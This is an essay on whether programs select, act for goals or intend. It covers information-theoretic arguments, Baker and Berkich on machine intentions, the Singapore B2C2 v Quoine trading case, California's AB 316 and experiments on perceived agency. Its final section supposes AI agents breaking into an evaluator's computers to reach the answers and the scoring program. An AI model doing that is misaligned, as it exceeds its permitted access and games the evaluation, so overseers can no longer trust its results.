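Wein is right that the scoring system can't account for the difference. However, the programmers also supplied the rules of checkers, which determine which moves win. In a sense the information about good play was there from the beginning, just as the answer to a long division is already there in the two numbers. The program still had to work it out through the tournaments, but the programmers didn't need to know what a good checkers player would do.

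The trial-and-error learner is a simpler case because its programmer gave it a rule to prefer the door with the better record, but didn't tell it which door that would be. It has no active information on its first attempt and 0.93 bits once it is experienced, which it gained by walking through doors.

Dembski and Marks call this kind of feedback external knowledge, and they compare it to the children's game in which someone calls "warmer" or "colder" to a child looking for a hidden object. The knowledge comes from outside the search, but not necessarily from a person. A man looking for the source of a draught in his house can also tell whether he is getting closer, although nobody hid it.

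### The dispute over ev

Tom Schneider's program ev simulates the evolution of binding sites, short stretches of DNA that a protein recognises and attaches to. Each organism starts with a random sequence. The program favours organisms that make fewer mistakes in recognising their sites, and copies them with random changes. In a standard run, 16 sites gain 4 bits each, or 64 bits in total, in 704 generations.

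Dembski suggested that Schneider had smuggled the information in through the instruction to select organisms by their mistakes. Schneider replied that he had set only a few things, such as the size of the genome and the number of sites. The program generated the random sequences after he had finished, and he never saw the individual selections. The sites gain information only if the program makes selections.

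Montañez and colleagues, including Dembski and Marks, later traced ev's success to two sources of knowledge. The first is the structure that recognises the sites, which makes some results more likely than others from the start. The second is a Hamming oracle, which reports how far a guess is from the target, as the other player does in the game Mastermind. They also found that a simple hill-climbing program used these sources more efficiently than ev's evolutionary algorithm did.

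A calculation by Dembski and Marks shows how powerful this kind of report can be. Suppose the target is a string of 100 ones and zeros, and a program starts with every digit wrong. The program changes one random digit at a time and keeps the change only if it brings the string closer to the target. On average, it needs

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100)

changes, or about 519. Guessing whole strings at random would take about 10³⁰ tries.

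Both sides in the ev dispute can therefore agree that the count of mistakes accounts for most of the program's success, but they disagree about what this proves. Schneider's critics can fairly say that he wrote the simulated environment as well as the organisms, so everything the organisms got from it was already in his program. Schneider can fairly answer that selection does the same job in nature, where no programmer counts mistakes. The critics' point doesn't apply to a program that gets its feedback from a real game against a person or from a real door. The better performance of hill climbing shows only that it makes better use of the information, not who supplied it.

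### When nobody wanted the goal

The checkers networks learned how to win by playing, but the goal of winning came from Chellapilla and Fogel. A program may find out for itself how to reach a goal that is still somebody else's. Wein himself points out that a fitness function defines the problem to be solved, not the way to solve it.

However, the goal that directs a program isn't always its programmer's goal. Suppose a person wants the two-door program to reach the right-hand room but types "left" by mistake. With five rollouts per door, the program will take the left-hand door 98% of the time, although nobody wants it to go there. If the person notices the mistake but can't get to the keyboard, the program will keep taking the left-hand door, because it is directed by the location in its memory.

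Similarly, the trainers of the CoinRun program wanted it to get the coin, but it had learned to go to the end of the level, so it ran past the coin.

The mistyped program would change doors if the percentages changed, always taking the door more likely to lead to the room in its memory. So the program is pursuing something, in the sense that its behaviour adjusts to reach it, even though no person wants it. We don't conclude that an arrow had a goal when it lands where nobody wanted it, but the arrow, unlike the program, would have flown in the same direction if the target had been somewhere else.

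This doesn't yet show that the program intends to reach the left-hand room. Someone might say that intending takes more than storing a location in memory and reliably heading there.

### Baker's argument that computers can't act

In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that computers can't act at all, because they can't form intentions. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out her argument and strengthens its wording, since she means that no machine could ever be an agent, not only that no machine is one yet. In outline:

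1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, one must be able to think of oneself in the first person.
3. No machine can think of itself in the first person.
4. Therefore no machine can be an agent.

Baker considers the first premise almost self-evident. She bases the second on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention, in which a woman intends to open a window if she is disposed to think, with approval, "I shall open the window." No description of the woman can replace the word "I". Oedipus, for example, can demand that someone find the killer of Laius, because he doesn't know that he is the killer. He could learn many facts about the killer without thinking "It was me." Baker adds that thinking of oneself as "I" requires knowing that one's thoughts are one's own, which is a kind of self-consciousness.

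Baker defends the third premise by arguing that machines only transform their input according to rules, and that no amount of third-person information compels anyone to move to first-person knowledge. For example, a warehouse robot might have in its memory the fact that robot 7 has a low battery. Even if it is robot 7, it won't go to the charger if nothing in its code connects that fact with its own wheels. A programmer could add "this machine is robot 7" to its memory, but she could say that this is only another fact about robot 7.

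She concludes from this that computers can't lie, ask questions, make promises or even try to avoid mistakes, because all of these require intentions.

### Berkich's reply

Berkich attacks the second premise rather than claiming that any robot is conscious, which he thinks roboticists would be daft to claim at this point. He replaces Castañeda's account of intention with Donald Davidson's. On Davidson's account, a man flips a switch with the intention of lighting the room if he is in favour of lighting it, he believes that flipping the switch will light it, and this attitude and belief cause him, in the right way, to flip it.

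The last few words exclude lucky accidents. In Davidson's example, Smith boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to go to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's attitude and belief caused him to board, and he got what he wanted, but only by accident.

On this account, the goal's location, stored in the two-door program's memory, corresponds to being in favour of something, because it determines what counts as a success. The totals from the program's rollouts correspond to the belief that the right-hand door will probably lead there. These totals cause the program to take that door, and they do so in the right way, through a comparison. If the total for the right-hand door instead set off a fault that happened to send the program through that door, the program would resemble Smith on his plane.

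The program can make this comparison without thinking "I". Berkich distinguishes between believing "I will reach the goal" and representing something that is in fact oneself as reaching the goal. Only the first requires self-consciousness. The two-door program's model predicts what will happen after taking a door, and the same program runs the model and takes the door, so it doesn't need a name for itself.

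The location and the totals may not amount to an attitude and a belief. Berkich concedes that someone still has to show that a computer can have such states, and he notes that Davidson thought even animals lack beliefs. Davidson's account would therefore rule out Dembski's rat, unless one reads "belief" more loosely than Davidson did.

Berkich also argues that Baker's requirement is too demanding for people. A caveman who has to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" will lose seconds and may die. This isn't a strong objection, because Castañeda's account requires only a disposition to have the thought, and being disposed to think something takes no time. Babies are a better example, because a baby who reaches for a bottle seems to be acting for a goal, although she may not yet be able to think of herself as "I".

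Baker later allowed for such cases by distinguishing a rudimentary first-person perspective, which babies and many animals have, from a robust one that only persons have. A dog that has buried a bone wants the bone, knows where it is and digs there. It reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself, and Baker calls this minimal agency. She also came to hold that artifacts are not inferior to natural objects merely because somebody made them for a purpose. Berkich suggests that extending her distinction to artifacts might allow machines at least minimal agency. The two-door program's "reasoning" has the same structure as the dog's: the goal is in the right-hand room, the right-hand door usually leads there, so take the right-hand door.

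Berkich thinks the third premise depends on too narrow an idea of programming. He compares programming in this narrow sense to a wind-up toy car that takes plastic disks with notched edges. Each pattern of notches sends the car along a different route, so whoever cuts the notches decides where it goes. But a machine can have sensors, learn from its mistakes, and evolve or write its own programs. Such a machine is like a toy car with an echo-locator and a disk that notches itself whenever an obstacle comes up. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers made their own maps and compared possible routes on the spot.

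This is a good answer to the claim that everything in a machine comes from its programmer, but it doesn't answer Baker's argument about the first person, because sensor data is still third-person information. A warehouse robot could detect with its camera that robot 7 has a low battery and still not go to the charger, because it doesn't recognize that it is robot 7. Berkich's case therefore depends on his attack on the second premise, that intentions require a first-person perspective. If that premise is false, it matters much less whether a machine could have such a perspective.

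He goes too far when he says that, strictly speaking, an evolved program has no programmer. Chellapilla and Fogel didn't write their networks' strategies, but they did decide to reward winning.

### Whether anything is at stake for the program

Someone who is satisfied with Davidson's account may still feel that reaching the right-hand room makes no difference to the two-door program. For this reason, some philosophers and biologists hold that an agent must maintain itself and have its own standards of success. A bacterium that swims towards sugar uses the sugar to keep itself going, and if it swims the wrong way for long enough, it dies. Finding sugar is therefore good for the bacterium, whatever anyone else wants. The two-door program runs equally well whether it reaches the goal or misses it, and a miss counts as a failure only because a person decided it would.

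Suppose the program controls a robot, the goal is a charging point, and the robot shuts down for good after missing it five times in a row. Reaching the goal then helps keep the program running. But the program still compares the same rollouts and takes the right-hand door 98% of the time, so its choice of door is no more directed than before.

Defenders of the view can reply that a battery isn't enough, because a living cell builds and repairs its own parts, while the robot relies on a factory for its parts and on a person for its goal. This is a real difference in how the two stay in existence, but it would take a further argument to show that only a thing that builds its own parts can select one outcome over another. Staying in existence isn't enough for selection either, since a candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns but doesn't compare outcomes.

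People pose a different problem for the view because they often act against their own survival. A woman who runs into a burning house to rescue a neighbour's child risks her life for a goal that has nothing to do with maintaining herself, and nobody would call her less of an agent for it. Perhaps she can care about the child only because she is a living thing that first cared about food and warmth. That would explain how she came to have goals at all, but not what directed her into the house.

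It is not clear why directed contingency should require having something at stake, though this may matter a great deal for other questions, such as whether switching off a program can harm it. Dembski's three marks of agency don't mention survival, and his example of a person writing with a fountain pen works whether or not the message helps the writer stay alive.

### Goals that people didn't choose

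Nobody chose to like sugar or to be afraid of heights. People also acquire goals through training. A manager might train a waiter to offer dessert to every table until he does it even at home. The waiter still chooses whether to recommend the cheesecake or the ice cream, even though his manager gave him the goal of selling dessert.

If a customer mentions that she has diabetes, the waiter may decide not to recommend the cheesecake, because he cares about more than selling dessert. The two-door program can't reconsider in this way, because it has only one goal and nothing to weigh against it.

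A programmer could give the exact planner something to weigh against its goal. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1 and that going through the right-hand door now subtracts 0.7. The right-hand door is then worth 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the left-hand door is still worth 0.2, so the planner takes the left-hand door even though this lowers its chance of reaching the goal. It now gives up one thing for another, as the waiter does, although a person decided how much each was worth.

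The waiter didn't decide from scratch how much each thing would matter to him either. He judged the goal of selling dessert by his concern for the customer, and that concern came from his parents, his temperament and his experience. He might examine that concern too, but he would have to judge it by something else he cares about. Nobody can choose all of their goals this way, because the first choice would need a goal to guide it. So if a choice were directed only when the chooser had chosen the goal behind it, no human choice would be directed.

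Unlike the planner, the waiter can ask whether he should care about the customer as much as he does, and come to care more or less as a result. Baker associates this kind of reflection with rational and moral agency, but she still counts dogs and babies, which can't reflect in this way, as minimal agents.

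## What the verdict permits us to say about software

Suppose the exact planner steers a delivery trolley in a hospital. Its goal is a charging point in the right-hand room, and a man is standing just behind the right-hand door. The trolley goes through that door and knocks him over. A witness might say that the program selected the door, acted for a goal, intended to knock the man over, or is responsible for his injuries. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone who has established one may still be wrong about the rest.

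### Selection, goals, intention and responsibility

A program selects an action if it takes that action because something in the program favoured that action over the others. The exact planner assigns 0.8 to the right-hand door and 0.2 to the left-hand door, and it goes right because 0.8 is higher. The two-door program with five rollouts per door also selects its door in most runs, but about 2.6% of runs end in a tie, and then a coin flip determines the door.

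A program acts for a goal if its selection serves that goal and would change to keep serving it. The trolley would have gone left if someone had moved the charging point to the left-hand room and updated the program.

Intention concerns a particular outcome. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the planner intended to reach the charging point but did not intend to knock the man over, because it would still have sent the trolley through the right-hand door if he had been certain to fall whichever door it took. The planner's model contains only the doors, the rooms and the goal, not the man.

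Someone deserves blame for an injury only if they could have understood that hurting people is a reason to act differently. Better prediction doesn't supply this understanding. If a technician adds the man to the planner's model and enters a penalty of 0.3 for hitting him, the right-hand door is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is still more than 0.2, so the planner predicts the collision and goes right anyway. We would call a hospital porter callous for doing this. But the planner can't evaluate whether 0.3 was too low, whereas the technician and the hospital managers who let the trolley run near patients can.

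An animal can act intentionally without being responsible for what it does. A dog that takes a sausage from a stranger's picnic intends to eat it, but its owner apologises and pays. People can also be responsible for harm they neither selected nor intended. A landlord who ignores a loose roof tile may have to compensate the person it hits, although nobody selected that person or wanted the tile to fall.

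Saying that a program selects something doesn't clear its makers of blame, though people sometimes deny that programs select anything because they worry it would. The planner selected the right-hand door, and the technician may still have been careless about what she told it to count.

### Two trading programs in Singapore

Courts have to settle disputes about programs even though philosophers have not agreed on what an agent is. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the Singapore International Commercial Court considered trades that computer programs made with nobody monitoring them.

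B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had written nearly all of its trading software, which normally calculated its prices from the best 20 orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, he had stored a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the fallback was about 250 times as high.

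On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders. The program stopped placing new orders, and the existing ones dwindled. On 19 April, Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine found out the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

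Quoine's main defence was mistake. A court can set a contract aside if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew. Quoine argued that no customer would willingly have paid 250 times the market price. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the judge, Simon Thorley, had to decide whose knowledge counted.

He said that the programs were deterministic and did only what people had programmed them to do. He compared them to a robot on a car assembly line and to a kitchen blender, and said they had "no mind of their own". One asks what the cook knew when she switched on the blender, but he held that for trading software one should ask what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant part. For the fallback price, that meant what he knew in June 2016.

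Boonen had earlier used a fallback of about 50 bitcoin. He said he lowered it to 10 partly so that exchanges wouldn't reject the order, and that he wanted a price B2C2 would not regret if somebody accepted it. Quoine's lawyers said he had set a trap for other people's errors. Thorley called this the most troubling aspect of the case, but he accepted that Boonen had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. Boonen hadn't believed that only a mistaken trader would accept the price, so the trades stood.

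Quoine appealed, and in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with Thorley about the contracts. They also extended the period in which the programmer's knowledge matters up to the moment of the trade. Otherwise, a programmer could learn of somebody's mistake after finishing the code, leave the program running to profit from it, and truthfully say that he had known nothing when he wrote the code.

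The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades. The answer seemed obvious to him, because when Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought this test was artificial, because the traders had agreed to let their programs make contracts without a last look and a court shouldn't add one afterwards.

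It made sense to examine Boonen's mind when considering the fallback price, because he had selected it ten months before the trades. Nothing in the program favoured 10 bitcoin over 9 or 11 when the orders ran out. It used 10 because he had stored that number. Mance wrote that the programs led to the trades "inexorably, although blindly". Dembski would call that necessity, since he reserves "blind" for chance, but both "inexorably" and "blindly" fit a program that applies a stored price without predicting who will accept it.

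Thorley deliberately left other kinds of program for later cases. He expected the law to develop, particularly where a computer is creating artificial intelligence and could be said to have a mind of its own. Quoine had also asked him to treat trading programs as legal agents of their owners. A legal agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller, rather than something with goals of its own. Thorley declined to give a view on the precise legal relationship between computers and the people who control or program them.

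### Whether random numbers should change the reasoning

The Court of Appeal defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, then restated this as a program that can't develop its own responses to varying conditions. These are different properties. The learner that switches doors after a failure draws no random numbers, so the same history always leads it to the same door. But its programmer doesn't know which door it will take on Friday, because that depends on what happens to it on Thursday.

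A program can also be random even when a person made every decision that matters. Boonen could have made his software vary each price at random by up to 1%. The program would then no longer have been deterministic, and its fallback price would have been anywhere between 9.9 and 10.1 bitcoin. But he would still have decided to ask for about 250 times the market price, and the court could still have asked him why.

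Adding a random number generator therefore shouldn't change whose knowledge a court examines, because otherwise a company could alter its legal position by connecting a source of electrical noise.

The reasoning is harder to apply when the program selects something that its programmer didn't. Suppose B2C2 had used a planner that simulated thousands of trading days for each possible fallback price, and it picked 10 bitcoin because, on a few of those days, the exchange broke down and customers' accounts bought at any price. The planner would have selected the price because it predicted a profit from other people's mistakes, while Boonen might never have looked at the simulations. This could happen whether the planner used random rollouts or an exact calculation.

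The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake. If Boonen had been honestly unaware of this, B2C2 would probably have kept the money. The court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, so a company that avoided reading its own simulations would be treated as knowing what they showed, but a company that read them and didn't understand them would not.

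Mance's test works better for such a planner because it doesn't require anyone to have known anything beforehand. Traders could be less sure that a completed trade would stand, though he would have limited this by refusing to undo a trade once an innocent third party had bought the goods. For programs that work out their own prices, his test seems better than letting a company profit from a plan because none of its staff thought of it.

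None of the judges needed to decide whether software can intend anything. A court might learn why the planner picked the price by examining its predictions, but would still have to decide whether B2C2 should keep the bitcoin.

### The autonomy defence in California

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) deals with responsibility more directly. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

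According to an analysis written for the California Legislature (2025), state law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and works for explicit or implicit objectives. Lawmakers were thus willing to describe software as having objectives and some autonomy, but they didn't conclude that it could take the blame from the people who built or used it.

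The section doesn't make those people automatically liable. They may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far somebody else was at fault. If a visitor had tampered with the trolley's wheels, for example, the hospital could say so.

A developer who may not say "the program did it by itself" could use evidence about foreseeability to make a similar defence: "nobody could have predicted that it would do this". But the developer would then have to defend what people did, including which tests they ran, how they responded to the warnings they received, and whether they met the expectations of a careful developer. That is a better subject for a trial than whether the program was autonomous.

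Random numbers give a developer only a weak excuse here, because the rate of errors they cause can be calculated. If the two-door program with five rollouts steered the trolley, nobody could predict which trips would go left because of unlucky draws, but anyone could calculate that about 20 in every 1,000 would. If the hospital kept people away from only the right-hand door, and the trolley hit a nurse behind the left-hand one, the hospital could hardly call the accident unforeseeable.

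### How people judge robots and fingers

Judges, jurors and users seldom read a program's code. They go by what they see, and a machine's manner can change their judgment even when people control it in the same way. Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues tested this in *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* with Cozmo, a small, non-humanoid toy robot on tracks.

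Their measure was indirect. Someone or something pressed a key, and a tone followed 0.5 to 1.5 seconds later. The participant then held down a key for as long as the gap had seemed to last. People usually underestimate this gap when they pressed the key themselves or watched another person press it. Psychologists take this as a sign that people connect the action with its result.

In the first experiment, 32 people estimated the gap after their own key presses, the experimenter's, the robot's, and a tone from a computer. They underestimated the gap after the robot's presses more than the gap after the computer's tone, but less than the gap after a person's presses. The results for the robot formed two clusters, with some people responding much as they did to a person and others much as they did to the computer.

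The second experiment, with 112 people, began with a five-minute game in which the participant slid a cube towards the robot and pulled it away before the robot could tap it. For half the participants, the robot seemed to play by itself and looked cheerful or disappointed after each turn. The other half could see the experimenter controlling the robot. In the timing task that followed, the experimenter controlled the robot for both groups, either in full view or from outside the room.

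| After the game | Robot seemed to act by itself | Experimenter visibly controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the robot's mind (1 to 9) | 4.32 | 2.31 |
| Rating of the experimenter's mind (1 to 9) | 8.28 | 8.29 |
| Underestimated the gap after the robot's key presses, compared with the computer's tone | Yes | No |

The robot selected none of those key presses in either group, so the higher rating reflected what people had seen rather than anything the robot could do. People still rated it far below the experimenter, so they didn't take it for a person. The groups differed in both the robot's emotional displays and the visible controller, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Even so, a programmer who made the left-door program play a cheerful tune after every trip might well raise people's opinion of its mind without making it select anything.

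Another mistake is to read intention into a movement because the movement suits a goal. In *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues showed people video clips of a finger strapped to a button. In every clip, the experimenter lowered the button with a metal stick, and the finger moved with it. But the researchers told viewers that the person pressed the button in some clips and that a device, which didn't actually work, pulled the finger down in others.

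The 41 people in the analysis called the movement intentional about 67% of the time when the finger was bent and 27% of the time when it was straight. A bent finger looks right for pressing a button. People who didn't mention the finger's posture when explaining their judgments still called the movement intentional about twice as often when the finger was bent, so they may not have realised how much the posture influenced them.

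Moore and Pope had earlier found that people mostly called such movements intentional, and some psychologists think we assume intention automatically and correct ourselves only with effort. Tidoni and colleagues dispute that the assumption is automatic. Their participants were quicker to call a bent finger's movement intentional than unintentional, but with a straight finger they were quicker to call it unintentional. If people automatically assumed intention, "intentional" should have been the quicker answer for both.

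The same shortcut would mislead someone who watched the left-door program while the goal happened to be on the left. Its movement would suit the goal, as the bent finger suited the button, and the observer might think the program was trying to reach the goal.

It is less clear whether unpredictability makes something look more like an agent. The LessWrong post that traced agency to bugs and uncertainty implies that it does. Tidoni and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar or unpredictable movement may look less intentional, but their evidence is thin. People called the bent finger's movement intentional 72% of the time when it began after 0.4 seconds and 60% when it began after 1.7 seconds, but the delay made no difference with the straight finger or overall. The post and the experiment may also concern different expectations. People expect a computer to do the same thing every time, so a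 surprise may suggest that it has a will of its own. An unexpected hand movement may instead suggest that something else is moving the hand, because people expect a hand to move smoothly towards its goal.

### A motive for a group of AI agents

An investigator of an accident or a break-in may have to go beyond impressions and name a motive. Suppose a developer is evaluating a group of AI agents, and some of them break into the university computers that hold the answers and the program that scores the agents' work. An investigator reads the messages the agents sent one another throughout and concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

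This is a claim about intention, and the record behind it contains much more information than a list of doors. But as with the language-model agent's sentence about the 9:10 train, the messages may not have affected what the agents did.

One could test the agents' motive by repeating the evaluation many times in a sealed copy of the systems, giving the agents a full explanation of the scorer in some runs and the answers in others. If the investigator is right, the explanation should remove most of their reason to break in, and the answers should remove less. The result might also differ between agents, since they may not all have had the same motive.

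Even if the test confirmed the agents' motive, the university could not decide who was responsible for the break-in without asking what the developer's staff could have foreseen and what they did to prevent it.
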